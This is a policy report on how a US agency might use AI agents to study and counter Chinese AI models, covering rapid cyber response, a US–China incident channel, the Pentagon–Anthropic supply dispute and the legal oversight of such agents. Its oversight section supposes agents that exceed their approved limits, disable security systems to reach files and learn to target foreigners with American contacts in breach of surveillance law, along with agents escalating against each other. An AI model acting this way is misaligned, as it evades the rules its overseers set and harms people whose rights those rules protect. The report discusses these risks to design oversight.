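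Harris and Harris cite the work on MAIM, but an American agency couldn't follow both plans. Deterrence gives China a reason to hold back only if holding back keeps its projects safe. If American operators attack from the start, China loses nothing by going as fast as it can and has a good reason to hide its work. Harris and Harris's proposal for much better intelligence on Chinese AI is easier to defend. They want this intelligence partly because it might let Washington choose not to build superintelligence if the technology looked impossible to control.

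### Acting at machine speed

All these plans raise the question of how much AI agents may do before a person decides. Smith thinks a response team might have "minutes to days" to act, and the lower end is realistic. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet, about 75,000 machines, within ten minutes. If an attack takes ten minutes and the duty officer needs thirty to understand it, requiring approval for every response means the response will come too late.

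But most of what a defender needs to do in those ten minutes is on its own network. An agent can disconnect a machine, block an address or cancel a password. If it is wrong, some people lose a few hours' work and an engineer reverses the change. The case for letting agents do this without asking a person first is strong. Speed matters much less for a counterattack, because by then the defender has usually contained the damage or suffered it.

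Before counterattacking, an agency also needs to know reliably whether an attack is happening. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An automated system that followed its instructions would have reported an attack.

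The defender also has to know who is responsible. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. AI agents make identification harder because they can falsify records, as some of the Hugging Face attackers did. Open-weight models also make it harder because anyone can download them. A tool built on DeepSeek might belong to Chinese intelligence or to another attacker, who might have chosen the model to make China look guilty.

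AI agents can also escalate a conflict with each other. Suppose two countries' agents each treat the other's response as a new attack and answer it within ten seconds. If an official on either side takes 20 minutes to step in, the agents will have exchanged at least 120 responses by then. Neither government would have chosen this result, even though both agents might have followed their rules correctly.

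After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said the US and China had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Neither has defined "major", and a cyber operation that quietly damaged a training run might not count.

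Human involvement may not be much of a safeguard either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

A workable rule would depend on where an action takes effect. Agents could act immediately inside the agency's own networks, and inside those of companies that had agreed beforehand, as long as the action could be reversed. Any action affecting other machines would need approval from a named person who had seen the evidence of who was responsible. Waiting for approval would sometimes delay the agency's response, but it would make it harder for a rival to provoke the agents into attacking a third country.

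### The US–China incident channel

A government that suspects a hostile attack can sometimes ask the other government about it directly. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

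This plan is more modest than Smith's hotline, since the announcement mentions only communication, not response teams or joint containment. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

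Progress since then has been slow. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the new dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also said he expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have published an alert threshold since.

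Military contacts have gone further. American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in early November, and their forces met again later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But The Korea Times reports that work on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because of disagreements among American officials.

The channel has some support in Congress. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in November that Beijing doesn't want rogue agents in its water systems any more than Washington does (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). The two countries do share that interest when it comes to accidents. Harris and Harris reported in 2025 that no security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China seriously, because distrust was too great and covered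 too many subjects. But a warning about an escaped agent requires much less trust than an arms treaty, since the country that receives it can look for the agent on its own networks.

A channel between rival states would be far less useful for deliberate sabotage than for accidents. A state that had secretly damaged a rival's training run would deny it on the channel, and after one such lie the other side would doubt later messages, including true ones about accidents. An agency that carried out covert operations against Chinese AI would therefore weaken the best means of explaining that another incident was a mistake.

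The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggested giving the new channel its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions, since engineers who already knew one another might keep talking even if ministers refused to.

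## Keeping the agency separate from AI companies and their consortia

An agency that used AI agents to study Chinese models would need good models to run those agents, and only a few private companies make such models. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with one of them, Anthropic, over how the military could use its models.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The next year they got their own version, Claude Gov, and the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

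In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

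On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats implied both that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

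Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with it. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still exchanging contract drafts with Anthropic's chief executive, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

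The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results. One law covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that description and that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under that law by two votes to one, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the law do.

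National Law Review points out that the majority's reading might apply well beyond AI, to any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have announced a decision yet, and until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according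 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### What an agency would have lost

The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what the military asks it. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

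The government itself caused the interruption that did happen. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had told its teams to pause any work it was funding that used Anthropic's models. An agency whose agents all ran on Claude would have had to stop work or ask for an exemption, and then test a replacement on its own tasks.

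It would also have had requests refused. In 2025 Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A team that studies dangerous models would send many more requests that look like attacks.

Anthropic's two red lines would rarely have affected work on Chinese models. The most likely exception is searching for people in the United States who use those models, which could mean examining data about large numbers of Americans.

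The government has also found it hard to do without the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the administration was defending the label while working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work. News reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling said the NSA had begun deploying it in April. Michael still stood by the label on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

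### NSPM-11's answer

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, is meant to keep suppliers from interrupting the government's work. Agencies must ensure in their contracts that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" the agencies' AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A company may still make changes that the government approves. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

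The memorandum also calls for AI from many suppliers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that agencies had 120 days to update their buying rules so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies.

This settles who controls a system once the government is using it, but not who decides which uses are lawful. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss both questions in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, lists four parties that could decide which uses are lawful: the company, the executive, the courts and Congress. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. That would help suppliers as well as agencies, because a company could rely on a statute even if the next administration read "lawful" more broadly.

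The clause changes little for Claude Gov, which Anthropic already had no way to switch off. It matters more for models that run on a company's own servers. It doesn't clearly cover refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery, because the company hasn't modified anything afterwards.

The clause also can't make a company sell its next model. If Chinese models trail by six to eight months, a copy the agency received in January would roughly match the best Chinese models by late summer. After that, the agency's agents would be weaker than some of the models they were studying. No contract clause stops a president from ordering agencies to drop a supplier, either.

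### The consortia

The agency would also have to deal with groups of companies, which differ in how much they share with the government.

| Arrangement | Members | Purpose | Exchange with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined later | Safety research and, since 2025, an agreement to share information about flaws and threats | Publishes research and advice; members have no general duty to pass on what they tell one another |
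| Project Glasswing (April 2026) | Anthropic and selected partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft | Using Mythos to find and repair software flaws | Anthropic has briefed officials and given government partners access to Mythos |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (proposed May 2026) | Major model and cloud providers | Detecting hostile AI agents and breaking up their operations | Could send reports of attacks to government and receive intelligence warnings |
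| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and outside audits of model safety | Companies make voluntary promises and officials agree deadlines with them |

The Forum would be useful to the agency because its members can combine what they each see of attacks. A Chinese developer blocked by one company may move to another, and neither company would see the whole campaign. However, reports from a few large American companies can't show what is happening to smaller ones. If the agency sat in on the Forum's meetings, it might also hear about product plans it had no reason to know about.

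A list of unrepaired flaws, such as Project Glasswing produces, is useful for attack as well as defence. According to The Next Web, Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month of testing. An intelligence service that received the details early might keep a few secret for its own operations. The NSA reportedly did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In 2017 somebody published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and attackers used the tool in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The part of the agency that receives such lists should therefore have to pass the flaws on for repair.

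The proposed exchange fits the agency's work best because it would deal with hostile agents directly. Rosen and Covino's plan would need clear rules about what a company may do to a customer based on a government tip. Otherwise the agency could get accounts closed without showing anyone its evidence.

The Accord has little to do with foreign models. Anthropic signed it four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, so the administration was treating the company as both a safety partner and a supply chain risk in the same week. Because the companies hire their own auditors, the agency shouldn't treat an audit as proof that a model is safe to run on classified work. It is also unclear whether the government will see the auditors' full findings.

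### Why separation matters

American AI companies can profit from findings against their Chinese competitors. The House chairmen's November report relied on an American company's tests of a Chinese competitor's model and recommended bans that would send customers to American developers. The tests may well have been accurate, but an agency that used such results without repeating the tests would lend its authority to a company with a direct interest in the outcome.

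Secret knowledge can also give one supplier an advantage over the others. Suppose three companies want to provide the agency's agents, and an engineer from one of them helps to test a secret Chinese model. She learns which abilities worry the government and which tests it uses. Her employer could then train its next model to do well on those tests, while the other two companies wouldn't know what she had learned. American procurement rules already treat unequal access to information as a conflict of interest, along with cases where a contractor judges its own or a competitor's work.

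Officials' advisers can also have conflicts of interest. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology. Its leaders, who work under Michael, include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Musk's company makes the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, so the department is now taking advice on technology from a competitor of the company it excluded. Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the exclusion. No public evidence connects Musk with that decision, which came almost seven months before the project began.

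In a lawsuit that is still unresolved, three watchdog groups argue that Project Meridian breaks the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced. In November a federal judge called the project's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

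Separation also protects the companies' customers. A company that depends on an intelligence service for contracts, clearances and warnings may find it hard to refuse when the service asks it to change a product. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a particular random-number generator the default in one of its products. Cryptographers suspected that the NSA could predict the generator's output and so read messages that relied on it. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. Changes to AI products would be easier to hide, since few customers could tell whether someone had trained a model to answer certain questions differently. This is another reason to leave testing of American products to civilians.

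The appeals court's ruling strengthens the government's position in any such conversation. An official wouldn't need to threaten a company if its managers already knew that, by refusing, they could lose all their business from defence contractors' military work.

### Why the agency needs the companies

Nguyen describes the United States as a large customer for technology it didn't design and can't replicate. An agency that refused all help from companies would struggle to understand what it was studying, and the 2024 coalition plan accepted this dependence.

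The companies are also often the first to see an attack. If a hostile group runs its agents on Claude or GPT, the developer can find the activity in its logs, perhaps weeks before a victim notices. If the group uses a Chinese open-weight model, cloud providers and victims are more likely to see the first signs, so the agency shouldn't partner only with model developers.

Seventeen former national security officials, including former DNI Avril Haines, made a related argument to the appeals court in October. They warned that excluding Anthropic could make the government lose access to advanced models while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also feared that developers would stop building safeguards if those the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. That would matter to an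 agency running thousands of agents, because it needs its suppliers to be frank about what their models do badly. Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons was partly a warning that its product wasn't reliable enough for that use.

### Ways to keep them apart

The agency could hold its own copies of the models it uses. Claude Gov is a partial precedent. Once installed, it stays the same until somebody replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Holding copies would keep the agency's questions secret from the developer and prevent a sudden shutdown. But the copies would become outdated, and the agency would still need the company to provide a better model a few months later. They would also attract foreign spies. American open-weight models would give the agency more independence, but they are weaker than the best closed ones.

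Buying from several suppliers protects against losing any one of them. In 1998 the US Air Force ordered launches from both Boeing and Lockheed Martin, partly so that a fault in one rocket wouldn't stop all its satellite launches. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses, which left the Air Force with two rockets from one supplier. Separate AI companies often use the same chips and cloud services, so one failure could affect several of them.

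Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the risks are independent, the agency has a 1% chance of losing both. But if each supplier's 10% includes a 4% chance of a shared failure, such as the loss of a cloud provider both use, and the rest is independent, the chance of losing both rises to about 4.4%. That is still less than half the risk of relying on one supplier. To get this benefit, the agency would have to use the second model for some of its daily work, because an untested spare could fail when staff needed it.

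A federally funded research centre could judge the evidence companies provide. These centres are private, mostly non-profit bodies that work for the government over many years. They can see government and company secrets, but they have to avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with companies for ordinary contracts. In the 1950s the Air Force let a private firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, direct the technical work on its long-range missiles. Manufacturers objected that the firm was learning their secrets and might become a competitor. In 1960, under pressure from Congress, the Air Force moved much of this work to a new non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, which wasn't allowed to manufacture hardware.

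A centre of this kind would be well suited to testing Chinese models, but it might struggle to match the companies' pay. It would also depend on the government for nearly all its money, so it might be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but not of the Pentagon. Non-profit status doesn't guarantee openness either. MITRE, which runs several of these centres, also leads the work on Project Meridian, and the judge questioned whether existing arrangements would protect the documents it holds.

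Cooling-off periods restrict people who move between the agency and its suppliers. US law bars some officials who handle contracts worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year. But an official can still favour a future employer before leaving. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, negotiated a job with Boeing while she was handling its contracts, and in 2004 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison. A long ban would also discourage AI engineers from joining the agency, because their knowledge dates quickly. The agency could use a short ban for most technical staff and a longer one for anyone who chose suppliers or saw their secrets. New recruits should stay out of decisions about their former employers and sell any shares in them.

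One-way channels would let companies report attacks without receiving secrets in return. American banks similarly report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. An AI company could report a suspected distillation campaign, and the agency would warn every affected company at once, so that no supplier got an early advantage. But people who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to improve them, as banks have long complained. Some warnings also concern only one company. If the agency learned that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a developer's weights, it would have to tell that developer privately, and should keep a record of what it said.

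The last option is a reserve of outside experts the agency can call in when needed. NSPM-11 proposes an AI National Security Strategic Reserve but, as Crowell & Moring note, doesn't explain how it would work. They ask on what terms the government would use private staff and their employers' confidential knowledge, and whether companies would come to see participation as a condition of winning contracts.

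The US Army tried a version of this in June 2025, when it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The four, who included Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, could keep their company jobs. These reservists bring current knowledge, but they return to employers that may want to sell to the officers they served with. Smith's plan to put company engineers under a joint command in an emergency has the same problem. The agency could recruit more of its reserve from universities, as the government has done since about 1960 with JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who hold security clearances. Few academics have trained a frontier model, however, so the agency would probably need company experts too, and a rule that they don't assess their employers' competitors.

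The agency should start with copies of models from at least two suppliers, because a dispute like the one in February could stop its work overnight. It should then have a research centre repeat any company test that the agency plans to cite against a Chinese model. Cooling-off rules and one-way channels are cheaper, but they work only if people obey them. Even with all these measures, the agency would still depend on the companies to sell it the next model, so it should find out what uses they will refuse before it builds its work around their products.

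## Who would oversee the agency

Even if the agency kept its distance from AI companies, someone outside the agency would have to check what its AI agents did. In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 loosened the United States' written rules on AI in security agencies. It replaced a detailed list of limits, which President Biden had approved in October 2024, with a shorter text that makes commanders and agency heads answerable for how they use AI.

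### What NSPM-11 replaced

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), or NSM-25, required each agency that used AI in national security systems to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and to list its riskiest uses of AI every year. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). NSPM-11 cancelled NSM-25 and the guidance that went with it.

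| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, and issuing reports based solely on AI without warning the reader | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A list of uses that need extra safeguards, including malicious software that lets AI rewrite code or spread without human oversight | No list |
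| Testing | For high-impact uses, a realistic test first, an independent review where practicable, and no use unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks | AI must be reliable and controllable; officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods |
| Reporting | A yearly inventory for the national security adviser, a yearly public count of waivers, and reports of misuse | Left to a governance policy due within 90 days |
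| Human responsibility | Named people accountable for AI-based decisions, trained operators, and protection for staff who report problems | Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible |

Some of the old rules would have applied to the proposed agency. Smith's "Hunter AIs" would probably have counted as high-impact, so before releasing them, officials would have had to assess their risks, test them and train their operators. If AI agents alone had written a warning about a Chinese model, it would have needed a label telling readers so.

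The framework also had large gaps. If a safeguard got in the way of critical operations, a chief AI officer could waive it for up to a year and then renew the waiver. The framework exempted evaluations of a product whose supplier was a target of national security action, and this exemption probably covered many tests of Chinese models. Like NSPM-11, the framework gave nobody a right to sue. It rested on the president's authority alone, so the next president could cancel it.

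*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, makes the main case against the change. It argues that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect people's rights but gives them little guidance on how. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because the law also protects many noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum can't take away rights that a statute grants, but an analyst who followed this wording might handle a permanent resident's messages less carefully than the law requires.

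Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum's promises on civil liberties unusually clear, but finds no dedicated body or reporting rule to enforce them. That criticism may be a little too harsh, because the governance policy, due by 3 September, was supposed to include reporting requirements and follow the government's civilian AI rules where appropriate. Those rules, in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), still require chief AI officers and risk management for high-impact uses. Some of the old safeguards could return, though officials could decide that few suit secret work.

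The argument for NSPM-11 is that accountability now runs through the chain of command. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, develops this argument further than Nguyen does. He finds more continuity than change between the two memoranda, and says experts from both parties have long wanted people, from the president down to the soldier, to answer for military AI. But he says this system works only if the people enforcing it respect other institutions' checks on them, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

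A clear chain of command makes it harder for an officer to blame the software. But it is a poor substitute for outside oversight, because everyone in the chain ultimately works for the president and would pass down an unlawful order from the top.

### Three things an agent might do

American law treats the various things the agency might do to a foreign developer very differently. For example, an AI agent studying a Chinese company might download its new open-weight model, collect its engineers' emails, including some to Americans, and disable a server the company uses in another country.

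| Act | Main rules | Who approves it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the model | Executive Order 12333 and procedures approved by the attorney general | Usually the agency's own staff | Nobody, for a single download |
| Collecting the emails through an American company | Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | The attorney general and the DNI, with a court's approval each year | The court and committees of Congress, through regular reports |
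| Disabling the server covertly | The covert-action statute | The president, in writing | The intelligence committees, normally beforehand |
| Disabling the server as a military operation | The law on military cyber operations | The president or the secretary of war | The armed services committees, within 48 hours if the operation is sensitive |

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, still sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies. It lets them collect public information, which would include model weights that anyone can download. But if the AI agent invented a person to open an account with an American website, separate limits on secretly joining organisations in the United States might apply. The model may also have memorised personal details about Americans from its training data. NSM-25 had told agencies to review their policies on acquiring and keeping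 such models, but NSPM-11 contains no such instruction. Executive Order 12333 governs only intelligence work, so it doesn't apply to civilian testers like CAISSI.

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's scope and rules once a year, but not each target. The law expired on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue until the court's last approval runs out, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. If one of the engineers were in California, the agency would generally need an individual court order to target him. Collecting his colleagues' emails abroad without an American company's help would usually fall under Order 12333, with no court involved.

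Before a covert operation against the server, the president would have to sign a "finding" that the operation supported identifiable foreign policy objectives and was important to national security. In an emergency, the president could decide first and put the decision in writing within 48 hours. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could tell only eight congressional leaders instead of the full intelligence committees.

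The covert-action statute exempts traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress said that secret military cyber operations normally qualify. Cyber Command could therefore disable the same server without a finding. Notice of the operation would go to the armed services committees rather than the intelligence committees, even if the latter had followed the agency's work on that developer for months.

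### Where agents strain the rules

These laws were designed for operations that people decide on one at a time, or at least slowly enough for lawyers to follow. If agents took 5,000 actions a day against a foreign network and a lawyer spent five minutes on each, the agency would need 52 lawyers working eight-hour days. In practice, officials would approve a category, such as "copy files from these servers", and trust the agents to stay within it. Agents can misjudge such limits, as the British test agents did when they mistook real people for part of an exercise.

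Some rules also depend on intent. An operation whose main purpose is to gather intelligence doesn't need a finding. But an agent sent to copy files might switch off a security system to reach them, and the owner would see that as an attack. An inspector can ask an officer what she meant to do, but an agent's explanation is less reliable.

A similar problem could arise under Section 702, which bars agencies from targeting a foreigner abroad in order to read a particular American's messages. An AI agent rewarded for useful reports might learn that targeting foreigners with American contacts produces the best ones, and start choosing them for that reason, without anyone ordering it to break the rule.

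Software can make it unclear what legally counts as a search. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts narrow a large set of results to one American's messages. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), the court treated using the filters as a search of that person, which needs approval, a written reason and a record. The tools didn't log it as one, so audits and the yearly count missed it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary by critics of the programme. An AI agent could go further than a filter. If an analyst asked who in the United States was helping the Chinese developer, the agent might read thousands of messages and name an American nobody had searched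 for.

Even a high compliance rate produces many violations when AI agents run many searches. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules in the year to April 2025. If AI agents ran 1,000 such searches a day at the same compliance rate, they would break the rules 14 times a day, or about 5,000 times a year. That rate also does not cover searches that nobody logged.

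A random sample of the logs would tell inspectors a good deal about common faults. If a share *r* of all actions breaks the rules, the chance that a sample of *n* actions contains at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, inspectors would need to check a sample of about 3/*r* actions, where *r* is the share of actions that break the rules. If one action in 1,000 breaks the rules, they would need to check 3,000, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. If one in 100,000 does, they would need to check 300,000, which would take five inspectors a year. Because the rare violations may be the worst ones, inspectors would also need the same automatic alarms as the agency's supervisors, plus one for when an agent names an American.

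Secrecy lets mistakes last longer. In 2009 the NSA admitted that it had misdescribed a phone records programme to the surveillance court for almost three years. The NSA was supposed to have specific grounds for suspicion before it automatically checked a phone number against the records, but only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on its alert list met that standard. The people whose records it had checked didn't know, so they couldn't complain. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. This lack of understanding would be even more likely with AI agents that write some of their own tools.

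### The American overseers in late 2026

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the widest powers. They can subpoena witnesses and documents and influence the agencies' budgets, and the law requires the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". Congress has done little to scrutinize the agencies since Trump returned to office, according to *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Over the same period, the administration fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers, including at least two who had worked on an assessment that contradicted its policy on Venezuela.

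Oversight will change after the elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, will take over the House Intelligence Committee in January. He told Reuters there was evidence that analysts hesitated to write about controversial subjects, and he plans to investigate retaliatory firings, contractors' ties to the administration and covert work overseas. Democrats have also said they will look into federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. In the Senate, they will control confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*).

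If the administration refuses to cooperate, National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* expects investigators to turn to private companies, which have more to lose by refusing. That would be less useful if the agency ran its own copies of the models, because the developers couldn't see what the agency had asked the models to do. The volume of records is another obstacle. Senate staff went through about six million pages for their 2014 report on the CIA's interrogation programme. CIA officers also improperly accessed the computers the staff were using.

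Inspectors general work inside the agencies but also report to Congress. They can demand records and interview staff, but they can't stop an operation. The CIA's director can block an investigation on national security grounds, though he has to give the intelligence committees his reasons. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general across the government without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. The remaining offices can still criticize their agencies. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general's office found that the FBI office that audits searches was understaffed, and it couldn't conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past".

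The surveillance court is the only court that regularly examines secret collection. It usually hears only the government's side, and it has no role in covert action. In March it objected to the search filters but still authorised another year of collection. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. In late October two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, complained that the government had published neither while asking Congress to renew the programme. Ordinary courts rarely help, because people have to show that the government harmed them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone had read their messages.

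The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body in the executive branch, can examine classified programmes and publish what it finds. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member when a quorum requires three, and it doesn't appear to have had a quorum since. Even a full board would be poorly suited to overseeing this agency, because its main legal task is to review measures against terrorism, and most work on Chinese models is unrelated to that.

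### How Britain does it

Britain involves a judge earlier. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister who approves a warrant for interception or hacking normally needs the agreement of a judicial commissioner, who has served as a senior judge. In urgent cases, the minister can issue the warrant first, and the commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it. The commissioners' office also inspects the intelligence services and has a panel of technical advisers. In the United States, no judge would have to approve an NSA operation to hack a Chinese company's server in China.

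The British system has gaps too. A minister alone can approve some operations abroad, which the commissioners review only afterwards. The commissioners also depend on what the services tell them. In 2023 a tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had held some people's data unlawfully for years. Judges and ministers had approved warrants without knowing that MI5's systems broke the rules.

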